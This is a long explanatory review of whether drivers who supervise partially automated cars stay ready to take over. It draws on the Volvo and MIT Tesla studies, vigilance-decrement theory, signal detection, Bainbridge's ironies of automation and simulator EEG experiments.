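# Functional vigilance in semi-autonomous driving: whether people who supervise an automated car stay ready to take over

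## What functional vigilance means and how it differs from attention in manual driving

Partial automation steers a car and controls its speed while a human driver stays responsible for watching the road and stepping in. Tesla's Autopilot is a well-known example. *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving* (Jalal Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi, 2024) cites an estimate that 60% of new vehicles sold in 2025 would have such a system. The driver becomes a supervisor, who watches the automated system and must intervene when it errs but does not control the car from moment to moment. Functional vigilance is the supervisor's ability to notice the events that matter and respond to them in time, which includes choosing when to take back control. Researchers disagree about how well ordinary drivers do this, partly because different studies use "attention" to refer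 to different measurements.

### Who has to watch the road

The usual names for degrees of automation come from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, an engineering standards body. Its scale runs from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5, full automation. In a one-page chart of the scale, SAE International (2021) describes Level 1 features as supporting the driver either with steering or with braking and acceleration, and Level 2 features, known as partial automation, as supporting the driver with both. It says that features at Level 3 and above "can drive the vehicle", but only under limited conditions at Levels 3 and 4.

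What separates Level 2 from Level 3 is the job of watching. A table in *Is partially automated driving a bad idea* assigns monitoring of the surroundings to the driver at Level 2 and to the system at Level 3. A Level 3 driver may therefore stop watching, and the car must issue a takeover request, a signal to resume control, when it can no longer cope. A Level 2 driver may get a warning too, but cannot count on one. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, give the example of an object in the lane that the car's sensors do not register: no signal comes, and the driver has to see the need to act unaided. An automation error without any warning is a silent failure. (Pipkorn and colleagues keep that term for malfunctions and treat limits that the manual declares as a separate case. The driver's problem is the same in both.)

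A car that steers itself across a whole city is still partially automated under SAE International's levels if a human has to catch its mistakes. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes Tesla's FSD Supervised, a successor to Autopilot that also handles city streets, as carrying out 100% of the "dynamic driving task" from the start of a trip to its destination, while the driver continuously monitors and stands ready to intervene. SAE uses the term more strictly. It counts watching for hazards and reacting to them as part of the driving task, and only systems at Levels 3 to 5 perform the complete task.

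The levels of automation assign duties, but they are not evidence that people can carry them out. Seppelt, Reimer and colleagues argue in *Considering the Human Across Levels of Automation* that industry standards do not yet fully address the human side.

### The two-part definition

*Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, a 2019 study by Lex Fridman and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), defines functional vigilance as two abilities. The first is "the ability of the driver to detect critical signals", such as brake lights ahead that the car is not slowing for. The second is an implicit ability to "self-regulate when and where to switch" between driving and supervising. Edward Niedermeyer, a critic of the study, quotes this definition in The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users*. Fridman and colleagues found no late responses in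 their recordings from Tesla cars.

A driver who turns the automation off before a construction zone, because it went wrong in the last one, has shown functional vigilance without facing an emergency. The MIT team counted such anticipatory reactions separately from rapid responses and from slow or missed ones, according to Rei's summary on the news site Slashdot, *MIT Study*.

Psychologists normally use "vigilance" to mean sustained watching, and they measure the vigilance decrement, which is how much worse people get at detecting rare signals the longer they monitor for them. Functional vigilance doesn't require continuous watching. A supervisor can look at the scenery on an empty, straight road and still be functionally vigilant, as long as they look back at the road in time. That seems reasonable, since manual drivers also look away, and nearly everyone would fail to meet a standard of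 unbroken attention.

Self-regulation makes functional vigilance harder to test. Drivers who self-regulate well will meet few hazards with the automation on, so their records will contain mostly easy cases and their ability to detect a hard one stays unknown. Self-regulation also depends on knowing where the system fails, and that knowledge can go out of date. In *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an interview study of people who use FSD, one participant described a car that handled a familiar route the same way each time and then "out of the blue it does something different."

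### What the steering wheel used to give the driver

In manual driving, the driver keeps correcting small drifts in the car's position and sees the result of each correction at once. If the driver stops paying attention, the corrections stop, and the car soon wanders towards the lane marking or closes on the vehicle ahead. The driver often notices the drift on looking up, and an observer can detect it from a record of lane position alone.

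Automation takes the driver out of that loop. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021), a review, reports that when a car takes over the steering, drivers stop looking at the stretch of road just in front of it, which they would use to adjust their position in the lane. *Drivers use active gaze to monitor waypoints during automated driving* (2021) suggests that they also have to work out where the car is about to go, which they would know if they were turning the wheel themselves. Drivers in that experiment looked further ahead under automation and followed each point on the road for a shorter time. The paper hypothesizes that they were compensating for greater uncertainty about the car's path.

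Pipkorn and colleagues quote definitions of three widely used terms from Merat and others. A driver is "in the loop" when physically controlling the car and monitoring the situation, "on the loop" when monitoring without physical control, and "out of the loop" when not monitoring, whether the driver or the car is steering. Merat and her co-authors regard these as points on a continuum. Functional vigilance concerns people who are supposed to be on the loop.

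A supervisor's lapse leaves no such trace. If the driver of a partially automated car reads a message for ten seconds, the car stays centred in its lane and keeps its distance. A data logger without a camera records the same thing it would if the driver were supervising carefully. The driver may not notice much difference either, because the car doesn't drift or give them a fright. The lapse has an effect only if the automation makes a mistake during those ten seconds.

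The contrast is not absolute, because manual driving does not expose every lapse and supervising can have advantages. In a driving simulation by Massironi, Petilli and colleagues (2025), reported in *Prepared for the expected but unready for the unexpected*, people braked more slowly when a distraction they expected failed to appear, but they held their lane more precisely. Lane position alone would have suggested that their driving had improved. *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (2023) likewise warns that measurements taken from the vehicle can miss fatigue or distraction that does not change how it moves. On the supervising side, the 2021 review cites a meta-study in which drivers who had a reason or an instruction to watch the traffic were more aware of their situation under automation, because they did not have the manual work to do. One FSD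 user in the 2026 interviews likened the arrangement to having "almost 2 sets of drivers," but this hoped-for benefit depends on the person continuing to pay attention.

### Four things called attention

*Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023), an interview study of Tesla users, has separate questions on where drivers keep their hands, where they keep their eyes, whether they monitor the car and its surroundings, and whether they stay prepared to take corrective action. Researchers in general make roughly the same division, using "attention" to mean eyes on the road, hands on the wheel, an understanding of the scene, or a timely and correct response.

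A person supervising an automated car can watch the road and still fail to respond to a hazard. Test-track experiments from Volvo Cars show this most plainly. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) had people supervise a highly reliable car for 30 minutes as it followed another vehicle. The vehicle in front then swerved out of the lane and revealed a stationary dummy car or a garbage bag about three seconds ahead. The supervised car neither braked nor gave a warning. The experimenters had told participants before the drive about the system's limits and their duty to supervise, and had reminded them during it whenever they looked away for too long. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers hit the object while looking at it.

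So neither eyes on the road nor hands on the wheel guarantee a response. Pipkorn and colleagues report that, of the same 76 drivers, 9 of the 30 who had to keep their hands on the wheel crashed (30%), compared with 12 of the 46 who did not have to (26%). When the two groups compared were equal in size and training, the hands-on drivers began to steer at a median of 1.31 seconds before reaching the object and the others at 1.58 seconds, a difference that could easily be due to chance. And 34 of the 46 drivers who were free to take their hands off avoided the object, so a good response does not require hands on the wheel beforehand, at least for an obstacle straight ahead. Pipkorn and colleagues acknowledge that the result might differ if the car suddenly steered the wrong way.

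The drivers who crashed lacked the third thing, an understanding that they needed to act. Pipkorn and colleagues used video to time each driver's first visible sign of surprise. Drivers who said afterwards that they had trusted the automation to handle the object showed surprise about 7.6 seconds before reaching it, practically the same as those with low trust (7.3 seconds). The high-trust drivers had noticed something, but they steered a median of 1.1 seconds before the object, compared with 1.9 seconds for the low-trust group, and every driver who crashed was in the high-trust group. Almost all the drivers who crashed said later that they had expected the car to act, and about a third of them never touched the wheel. Drivers rated their trust after the event, so the crash may have influenced the ratings, though not the timings. Pipkorn and colleagues treat the link with trust as an association.

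At a more basic level, drivers can also look at something without taking it in. Jalal Eddine and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Strayer and others, in which drivers talking on a phone were as likely to look at roadside billboards as other drivers were, but remembered fewer of them. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, a failure to notice what is in plain view. In their own simulator study of 27 people, Jalal Eddine and colleagues found that drivers looked at more billboards under partial automation than when driving manually, and later recognised more of them. These drivers were taking in what they saw, but the billboards had nothing to do with supervising the car. The simulated road had no vehicle ahead in either drive, so the study did not test whether they would have braked for one.

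A driver can also see the hazard and still act late. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a 2026 simulator study, found an isolated difference in how soon drivers first looked at a pedestrian, but notes that it may be due to chance. But drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later under hands-off Level 2 automation than in manual driving, and had less time left before a collision when they made it.

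Functional vigilance is measured by the fourth thing, the response, because responding is the supervisor's job. Eyes, hands and understanding are ways of predicting the response, and some of them predict it fairly well. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a further analysis of the Volvo drives in which 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road ahead during the half hour before the conflict. A driver monitoring system, the camera or wheel sensor that a car uses to estimate whether its driver is attentive, has to rely on such predictors because its estimate is needed before a near-collision happens.

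Judging vigilance by a driver's response has its own flaw, because a driver can respond in time by luck. A driver who brakes for an exit just before traffic stops ahead is counted as having responded in time to a hazard he never saw. One good outcome is therefore weak evidence of vigilance, so a study needs many.

### The time budget, worked through

A driver responds to a hazard in time if they respond within its time budget, which is the period from when the hazard becomes visible to the last moment when a response can still avoid it.

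For example, a car is travelling at 120 km/h, or 33.3 metres per second, on a motorway when a stopped vehicle comes into view 200 metres ahead, and the automation does not react. Braking distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, so at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, the car needs about 79 metres to stop. It can therefore travel 121 metres before the driver must brake, which gives the driver a time budget of about 3.6 seconds. The time to collision, which is the distance to the vehicle divided by the closing speed, is longer, at 6 seconds when the vehicle first comes into view.

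Suppose that the driver needs 1.5 seconds to recognise the stopped vehicle and get the brakes on. About 2.1 seconds remain. If an off-road glance, a look away from the road ahead, begins just as the vehicle comes into view, its length decides the outcome:

| Length of glance away | Distance left when braking starts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 150 m | Stops with 71 m to spare |
| 1 s | 117 m | Stops with 37 m to spare |
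| 2 s | 83 m | Stops with 4 m to spare |
| 2.5 s | 67 m | Hits at about 48 km/h |
| 3 s | 50 m | Hits at about 73 km/h |
| 4 s | 17 m | Hits at about 107 km/h |

A driver can look away for two seconds and still stop in time, but looking away for half a second longer can lead to a serious crash. Drivers can therefore look away hundreds of times without consequence and without learning whether the next glance will be safe.

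A driver who spends three seconds watching the stopped vehicle and waiting for the car to brake covers the same 100 metres as one who spends them on a phone, and hits the vehicle at the same 73 km/h. The Volvo drivers who crashed lost their time by watching and waiting.

Drivers have a larger time budget if the next lane is clear, because they can steer around the vehicle later than they could brake for it. In the Volvo experiments, all 55 drivers who avoided the object steered, and only 6 of them also braked. The budget also depends on speed and sight distance. At that track's top speed of 70 km/h, with the object 60 metres away when the lead vehicle pulled out, the same hard braking would have left a budget of about 1.7 seconds.

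### What a study has to measure

To show functional vigilance, researchers first need to count the hazards that drivers met while supervising, using a source other than the drivers' own reactions, such as video of the road ahead. If they start from disengagements, the logged moments when the automation switches off, they miss the hazards that neither the driver nor the automation responded to. Business Insider reported that the MIT study had this gap, which its researchers acknowledged.

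Measuring functional vigilance also requires data on the hazards that drivers missed, including those that ended harmlessly. When the automation brakes correctly for a queue of traffic, the vehicle record looks the same whether the supervisor was ready and saw no need to act or was asleep. Only a camera on the driver can begin to distinguish the two, and even that shows the driver's eyes and hands, not what the driver would have done if the car had not braked.

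Last, it has to compare each response time with the time available for that hazard, because a fixed cut-off can misjudge responses. Business Insider described the MIT team's rule as one second, with anything slower counting as late. That rule would fail the motorway driver who takes 1.5 seconds and still has two seconds to spare, but pass a driver who takes 0.9 seconds when the hazard allows only 0.7. An average can also hide a dangerous delay. If a driver starts braking one second after the stopped vehicle appears on 99 occasions and five seconds after it appears on the hundredth, the average is 1.04 seconds, but the hundredth occasion ends in a collision at about 91 km/h.

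## Why monitoring is expected to fail, and when it might not

Long before cars could steer themselves, psychologists expected human supervisors to do badly, an expectation that goes back to wartime experiments on radar operators. Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument about industrial plants, the best-known case against relying on human monitors, draws on the same line of research. But researchers who studied how people share their attention among instruments concluded that somebody watching a very reliable machine may be right to look at it less.

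### Mackworth's clock

In 1943 Norman Mackworth took on the problem of British airmen who missed German submarines on their radar screens. He reproduced their working conditions in a laboratory (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*). Observers watched a six-inch pointer move round a plain white surface, one step a second, and had to report when it occasionally skipped a step (Shalev, 2022, *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*). Shalev puts the rate at 12 skips in 20 minutes, or one movement in 100, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* puts it at about 12 per half-hour, or about one in 150.

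When observers watched for two hours without a break, their detection rate fell by roughly 10 to 15 per cent over the first half-hour, then declined more slowly. Observers who took a 30-minute break after the first half-hour recovered fully. Others did the same task while waiting for a telephone message. They did worse overall until the call came an hour in, encouraging them to try harder, and then their performance rose sharply.

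The encouragement may not have been what helped. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, count the call as an interruption and report that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect in Mackworth's studies. Giving them feedback on their performance did help.

Supervising an automated car is long and mostly uneventful, like the clock test, but the test's signal, a skipped step, is faint and gone within a second. Klein and Feltmate report that the British psychologist Donald Broadbent later concluded that detection does not fall over time when signals stay in view. A stopped lorry stays in view and gets larger, but only for the few seconds of the driver's time budget. The comparison can also make drivers seem more likely to stay vigilant than they are, because Mackworth's observers had a signal to catch every two minutes or so, while the driver of a good automated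 car may have nothing to catch for weeks.

The curve is also an average. Hemmerich and colleagues cite work in which individual results rarely followed the smooth decline seen in pooled data, so half an hour is not a limit that applies to any particular driver.

### Why detection falls

Some psychologists attribute the decline in vigilance to overload. They argue that watching for a faint signal is hard work that uses up limited mental resources faster than the observer can restore them. This explains why people find vigilance tasks tiring and stressful. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* points out that older theories, based on falling arousal, predicted the decline but not the fatigue and stress.

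Others blame underload, arguing that the task is so monotonous that people stop engaging with it and carry on mindlessly. In one version of this theory, their attention shifts to their own thoughts, known as mind-wandering.

Some newer theories explain failures of monitoring without assuming that anything runs out. In the opportunity-cost model, people continually and mostly unconsciously weigh the benefit of continuing the task against the benefit of doing something else, and adjust their effort accordingly. In the resource-control account, mind-wandering is the default state, and people get worse at preventing it as the task goes on.

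*HD-tDCS mitigates the executive vigilance decrement only under high cognitive demands*, a study of brain stimulation, describes how to test the overload theory against the underload theory. If vigilance declines because mental resources run out, it should decline faster when people have more to do, whereas if boredom is the cause, it should decline faster when they have less to do.

*Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* cites experiments in which accuracy fell further when the task also loaded people's working memory, as overload theory predicts. Hemmerich and colleagues cite others in which people did worse on an undemanding task than when they had two tasks at once. These results could be reconciled if a moderate load is best. One recent study found a decline at low and high loads but none in between, though another study did not reproduce that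 pattern.

If detection declines because an observer's resources are depleted, it should not recover without rest, yet Mackworth's observers improved as soon as they received a telephone call. Chong and Baldwin (2021), in *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue*, describe an experiment in which people whose rewards depended on their performance did better at a vigilance task and stayed engaged for longer. In a review of recent studies, *Advances in vigilance research*, Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) likewise report that performance declined less in people who were more motivated and interested. These results count against simple depletion and fit the idea of shifting effort. They are not decisive, since Hemmerich and colleagues cite a study in which rewards improved performance only briefly, and a defender of depletion can say that people were drawing on a reserve.

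*A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* tested the resource-control account directly and found that vigilance declined together with executive control, the ability to keep one's mind on a goal. However, Hemmerich and colleagues describe the correlation between the two declines as relatively small and mention another study in which executive control did not decline. Lupiáñez and colleagues conclude that no single theory proposed so far explains everything.

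The theories differ on which trips are most dangerous for a supervising driver. Under the depletion theory, the worst case is a long spell in heavy traffic, while under the underload theory it is an empty motorway. If drivers shift their effort to whatever seems more worthwhile, the risk is greatest when they have an appealing alternative to monitoring, such as answering a message.

The psychologist Peter Hancock makes a more basic objection: the experiments themselves largely produce the decrement. He argues that people's performance declines because somebody else has imposed the watch on them. Mackworth's observers could not choose when to pay attention, and nothing happened to them if they missed a skip. A driver, by contrast, chooses to switch the automation on, can switch it off, and could die after missing a hazard. Hemmerich and colleagues accept that laboratory tasks are artificial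 but reply that similar declines appear in military monitoring and in studies of automated driving.

### Less able to see, or less willing to respond

Detections can fall because people see less or because they want to be surer before they respond. Researchers can use signal detection theory to separate these possibilities by counting both hits, which are responses to real signals, and false alarms, which are responses when there was no signal.

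The theory assumes that every event gives the observer some amount of evidence. Signals give more evidence on average, but the amounts vary and the two ranges overlap. The observer responds whenever the evidence passes a threshold, called the criterion. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, and c is the position of the criterion relative to the midpoint between them. If z converts a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve, then:

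d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½[z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

A positive c means that the person leans towards not responding.

A hypothetical observer starts a session with 90% hits and 5% false alarms. Since z(0.90) is 1.282 and z(0.05) is −1.645, d′ is 2.93 and c is 0.18. An hour later, hits have fallen to 70% and false alarms to 1%, so d′ is 0.524 + 2.326, or 2.85, and c is 0.90. The observer's ability to detect signals has barely changed, and hits have fallen mainly because the observer has become less willing to respond.

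The same fall in hits can have another cause. Suppose that the observer's eyesight and criterion never change, but that for 22% of the time the observer is daydreaming and responds to nothing. Hits and false alarms both fall by 22% of their starting values:

| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of session | 90% | 5% | 2.93 | 0.18 |
| Later, less willing to respond | 70% | 1% | 2.85 | 0.90 |
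| Later, absent 22% of the time | 70% | 3.9% | 2.29 | 0.62 |

An observer who is not attending appears to have lost sensitivity and become more cautious, though neither has happened. Klein and Feltmate make this point in general terms and treat not attending as a third possible cause of the vigilance decrement.

Psychologists have argued about which cause dominates since 1963, when Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found only a stricter criterion, while Jane Mackworth and a colleague found a loss of sensitivity. In the late 1970s Raja Parasuraman proposed that sensitivity falls only when events come quickly and the observer must compare each one with a remembered standard. A 1995 analysis found a loss of sensitivity in the vast majority of 138 experimental conditions, across many kinds of task.

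This apparent loss of sensitivity may be partly an illusion, because false alarms are so rare in most vigilance experiments. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, explain that if people raise almost no false alarms at the start, the rate has no room to fall, so a stricter criterion looks like lost sensitivity. Suppose hits fall from 90% to 70% while the recorded false alarm rate stays at 0.1%. Calculated sensitivity (d′) drops from 4.37 to 3.61. The observer might really have kept the same sensitivity and cut false alarms to about one in 17,000 non-signal events, but an ordinary experiment has too few events to show this.

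More recent studies, which estimate lapses of attention separately, mostly favour a stricter criterion and more frequent lapses over a loss of sensitivity. Lupiáñez and colleagues cite a 2026 study by McCarley and others whose title reports changes in "bias, lapse rate, and guess rate, but not sensitivity".

For drivers this is fairly encouraging, because a person who can still see the hazard may only need a reason to act on it. But the driver of a reliable car has good reasons not to act. Most of the time, when the gap to the vehicle ahead closes quickly, the car brakes by itself, so a driver who steps in has raised a false alarm. A driver who learns this will wait for stronger evidence next time. The drivers in the Volvo experiments who watched an obstacle and waited for the car to act fit this description better than any theory of visual fatigue, although those experiments did not measure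 false alarms.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about chemical plants and power stations, with some examples from aircraft. A designer who considers human operators unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves them the tasks the designer does not know how to automate, usually monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both tasks.

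Bainbridge based her case against monitoring on Mackworth's work. After about half an hour, she wrote, even a highly motivated person cannot keep paying effective visual attention to a source on which very little happens. She concluded that monitoring for unlikely faults is "humanly impossible" and that an alarm has to do it, which leaves the question of who notices when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

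"Impossible" is too strong for what Mackworth found. His observers missed more signals after half an hour but still detected others, and a break or a phone call restored their performance. Her argument is stronger when she adds that operators will not monitor a system well once it has worked acceptably for a long time. That depends on their experience of the system, so a rested operator would do no better.

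Taking over is also hard because physical skills fade without practice, particularly the timing and size of corrections, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may handle the process like a beginner. Knowledge of how the process behaves fades too. Operators also need time to build up a sense of what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge reports that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who has to take over suddenly has very little information to act on, and conditions are probably unusual, since the automation would otherwise have coped.

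People who have been supervising automation perform worse when they have to resume control, because they have lost skill, awareness of the situation, or both. Human-factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. The two losses happen on different timescales. A driver who uses automation on motorways but drives manually in town gets regular practice, so they may keep their skill. But drivers can lose awareness within seconds, and one who looks up from a phone has to find the other vehicles again before deciding where to steer.

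Bainbridge also noticed that a good controller can hide its own failure by correcting for a growing fault, so the operator sees nothing unusual until the fault is beyond control. She wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". A car that compensates smoothly for a badly marked lane until it suddenly can't would have the problem she described.

Her remedies depend on how fast a failure develops. If the process can run for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, manual shutdown is reasonable. If the failure develops within a few seconds, she says a reliable automatic response is necessary. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says they should not build the process. The time budgets in the motorway example are also a few seconds. Drivers do have an advantage over her operators because they have practised braking and steering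 for years, and she allows that thoroughly learned responses can "buy time" in slower failures.

Her last irony is that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little experience of intervening. A plant can train its operators in a simulator, but most people who buy a partially automated car get no comparable practice.

### Complacency

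Bainbridge described an operator who stops watching a system that has long worked well. Parasuraman and colleagues turned this into a measurable concept, automation complacency. They used the term to mean monitoring an automated system less than its real risk of failure warrants, and therefore missing failures that would otherwise have been caught. The best-known evidence for the idea is a 1993 flight-simulation experiment.

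The vigilance decrement grows with time on the task and a rest can remove it, whereas complacency comes from what a person believes about the machine. A well-rested driver can therefore be complacent in the first minute of a trip, and a new driver who overestimates the car because of its advertising can be complacent without any good experience of it.

To identify too little monitoring, the definition needs a standard for the right amount. Counting missed failures does not provide that standard, because even a person who divides attention as well as possible will sometimes be looking elsewhere when something goes wrong.

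### When looking less is rational

In the 1960s, the engineering psychologist John Senders found that people watching several dials looked more often at the ones that changed faster, which makes sense because a dial that hardly moves gives little new information. Neville Moray, who took up the subject in *Attention, Control, and Sampling Behaviour* (1976), later applied the same reasoning to complacency. Someone who rarely checks a machine that rarely fails may be checking it as often as they should, so a researcher has to work out the right rate before calling them complacent.

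The right rate depends on how often hazards occur, what a miss costs, and what a look costs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each look at the road covers a window of 3.6 seconds, or a thousandth of an hour. Any hazard in that window that needs the driver will be caught if the driver looks and missed otherwise. A miss costs 10,000 units. A look costs 1 unit, in effort and in whatever else the driver would have been doing. The expected gain from a look is the chance of a hazard in the window multiplied by 10,000:

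| Hazards the car will not handle | Chance of one in the window | Expected gain from a look | Worth a cost of 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 an hour | 0.5% | 50 | Yes |
| 1 in 10 hours | 0.01% | 1 | Break-even |
| 1 in 200 hours | 0.0005% | 0.05 | No |

With the worst of these cars the driver should look constantly. With the best, each look costs twenty times what it gains.

Taken literally, the last row implies that the driver should never look at the road, but the model leaves out a lot. Hazards are not spread evenly, so a sensible driver would look up for roadworks and junctions even if the average hazard rate was tiny. Fridman and colleagues included this self-regulation in functional vigilance. What the driver gives up by looking also varies. A driver with nothing else to do gives up almost nothing, and if that loss were 0.01 units, a look would be worthwhile even with the best car. A phone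 increases the loss because the driver misses something by looking away from it, and here the sampling argument overlaps with the opportunity-cost theory of the decrement.

Sampling models do not always justify checking reliable automation less often. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes a model of a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automated. In that model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. When the model was applied to earlier experimental data, the monitoring of people with constant, highly reliable automation came out as more "expensive", at least at first. Whether reliability justifies looking away therefore depends on the task and the costs the modeller assigns.

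Even a driver who does this calculation perfectly may reach an answer that other people should reject, because the 10,000 units count only the driver's own loss from a miss. The driver gets all the benefit of looking at a phone, while pedestrians and other motorists bear part of the risk. In the best car, a look at the road becomes worthwhile once the total loss to everyone exceeds 200,000 units. If that loss is 1,000,000 units, each look gains 5 units. A regulator also sees the total number of hazards across all drivers. If a million people each supervise such a car for an hour a day, they will meet 5,000 hazards a day, although each driver meets one only about every seven months.

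Drivers would also find it hard to learn whether hazards are rare enough for society. The private break-even point is one hazard in 10 hours. If hazards came at random at that average rate, there would be only a 5% chance of going 30 hours without one, so 30 quiet hours are decent evidence that the car does better. At a cost of 1,000,000, the break-even point is one hazard in 1,000 hours, and the same confidence would take 3,000 quiet hours. At an hour a day that is about eight years, during which the manufacturer may have changed the software many times. A driver can therefore have good reason to trust the car after years of uneventful driving, given the driver's own costs, while having far too little evidence to justify that trust given the costs to everyone else.

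### What theory cannot settle

All these arguments imply that people will probably catch a smaller share of hazards as hazards become rarer. None of them shows how large this effect is on a real road, which determines whether better automation makes supervised driving safer.

Suppose an early version of a car meets 10 hazards it cannot handle in 1,000 hours, and its drivers miss 5% of them, or 0.5 per 1,000 hours. An improved version meets only one such hazard in the same time. If its more relaxed drivers miss 30% of these hazards, the number missed falls to 0.3 per 1,000 hours, but if they miss 60%, it rises to 0.6. Mackworth's clock, Bainbridge's control rooms and the sampling model are compatible with either percentage.

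## Experiments on attention during long supervised drives

Theory predicts that people will miss more hazards the longer they supervise, but not how many more or how soon. Researchers have measured this in simulators and on test tracks, during drives lasting from two minutes to an hour. Some studies found a steep decline in attention and others found almost none. Much of the difference comes from what the drivers had to detect.

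### Hazards at the roadside

In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018) tested whether watching the road for hazards during automated driving produces a vigilance decrement. As Greenlee described the task to the radio station KTTZ, students sat in a simulated car that drove itself past vehicles at intersections. Some had stopped safely, while others stuck out into the student's lane, and the automation did not detect these. The students did worse the longer they sat there. In a follow-up experiment, accuracy dropped by 7 to 21 percent over 40 minutes, according to New Atlas.

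The researchers explained the decline differently. New Atlas reports that DeLucia thought complacency was the most likely cause, because people get used to the car doing the driving. Greenlee told KTTZ that the task's high attentional demands caused the decline, and that its size depended on how difficult and complex the task was. A decline that varies with difficulty fits Greenlee's explanation better, because making the vehicles harder to tell apart gives drivers no reason to trust the car more.

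A long drive could produce such a decline without any automation, so in 2022 Greenlee and his colleagues gave the same 40-minute task to people driving manually and to people supervising. The supervisors became worse at telling dangerous vehicles from safe ones and raised more false alarms as time passed. Two accounts of the manual drivers differ, though in both the decline was worse under automation. Scanlon, Küppers and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the road*, write that these drivers also detected fewer hazards over time, but that their ability to tell dangerous vehicles from safe ones and their false alarms held steady. Jalal Eddine and colleagues report that the manual drivers' performance did not change.

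As the drive went on, the people supervising the automated car in Greenlee's experiment had fewer hits but more false alarms. Growing caution about reporting hazards can't explain this, since it would have lowered both. Either they had become worse at telling hazards from non-hazards or they had started to guess.

In Rice University's press statement *warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019), Greenlee concluded that drivers clearly do not stay alert and that the problem "gets worse as time passes." The task gives only limited support for such a broad conclusion. Scanlon and colleagues note that in one of the Greenlee experiments, the hazardous vehicle was visible for only 200 milliseconds. A supervisor on a real road would usually have seconds to notice a vehicle blocking the lane.

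### A hazard that stays in view

Scanlon and colleagues adapted the task so that each vehicle stayed in view for 3.5 seconds. Their 28 participants each completed two one-hour night drives in a simulator at 80 km/h. In one they steered against gusts of wind, and in the other they supervised while the car steered. A parked white car appeared every four to six seconds, and 12 to 15% of these cars protruded into the lane, or roughly 100 hazards an hour. Participants pressed a button when they saw a protruding car.

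This time there was hardly any decline. Accuracy was 98.8% when supervising and 98.9% when driving manually. If those figures include correct decisions to ignore safely parked cars, the miss rate could still be about one hazard in eleven. Supervisors responded slightly faster than manual drivers for the first 20 minutes and then slowed to about the same response time, but the difference was not significant in any ten-minute block.

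The participants nevertheless became sleepier. On a seven-point scale, average sleepiness rose from 2.6 before driving to 4.7 after the supervised hour and 4.3 after the manual one. Eye closure, measured with an eye tracker, roughly doubled during the supervised hour and was higher than in manual driving throughout. Electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp, showed stronger alpha waves under automation. Alpha waves, which cycle 8 to 12 times a second, tend to strengthen as people pay less attention to the outside world. The participants' alpha waves also strengthened over time, but at a similar rate in both drives.

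Drowsy people can evidently still press a button for a conspicuous car they are expecting. Scanlon and colleagues regard the EEG changes as an early warning because these appeared before changes in behaviour. They have some support for this, since among 21 participants, those with stronger activity in two other frequency bands, theta and beta, also strayed further from the centre of the lane when driving manually, with correlations of about 0.6. But this compares different people, so it doesn't show that a given supervisor is about to miss something when their brain rhythms change.

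### Using sounds to measure attention

Researchers can also measure a supervisor's attention by playing sounds and recording how the brain responds. The response to one sound is too small to pick out from other brain activity, so they play many sounds, align the recordings to the start of each sound, and average them. Averaging largely cancels out activity unrelated to the sounds and leaves an event-related potential, a sequence of peaks and troughs. One peak, the P3, comes roughly 250 to 400 milliseconds after the sound, when the brain is working out what the sound is and whether it matters. Researchers usually take a larger P3 to mean that the person gave the sound more attention.

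*Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving* (Solís-Marcos, Galvao-Carmona and Kircher, 2017) used this method with 20 young adults in a simulator. Each person completed six drives of about five minutes, three manual and three partially automated, in random order. A tone sounded every second. A fifth of the tones were high-pitched, and participants pressed a button when they heard one. The automated car occasionally strayed slightly in its lane, and participants could correct it or wait for it to correct itself.

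The P3 was smaller under automation, and participants found the automated drives less mentally demanding. Fatigue is an unlikely explanation, because the drives were short and the researchers never scheduled three automated drives in a row. They attribute the smaller P3 to underload, which they think reduces attention to other tasks as well as to driving.

Time had a separate effect. From the first drive to the sixth, the P3 shrank and participants reported more sleepiness, whether or not the automation was on. It seems that attention drops soon after the automation takes over, and that fatigue then builds up as it would in any monotonous drive.

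Neither effect made participants worse at the task. They responded correctly to more than 98% of the tones in every condition, and they got faster until the fourth drive, probably through practice. The P3 can therefore shrink while performance improves.

A smaller P3 is also hard to interpret on its own. It can occur in overloaded drivers, who are busy with the road and have little attention left for sounds, or in underloaded drivers, who have disengaged and may not bother with them.

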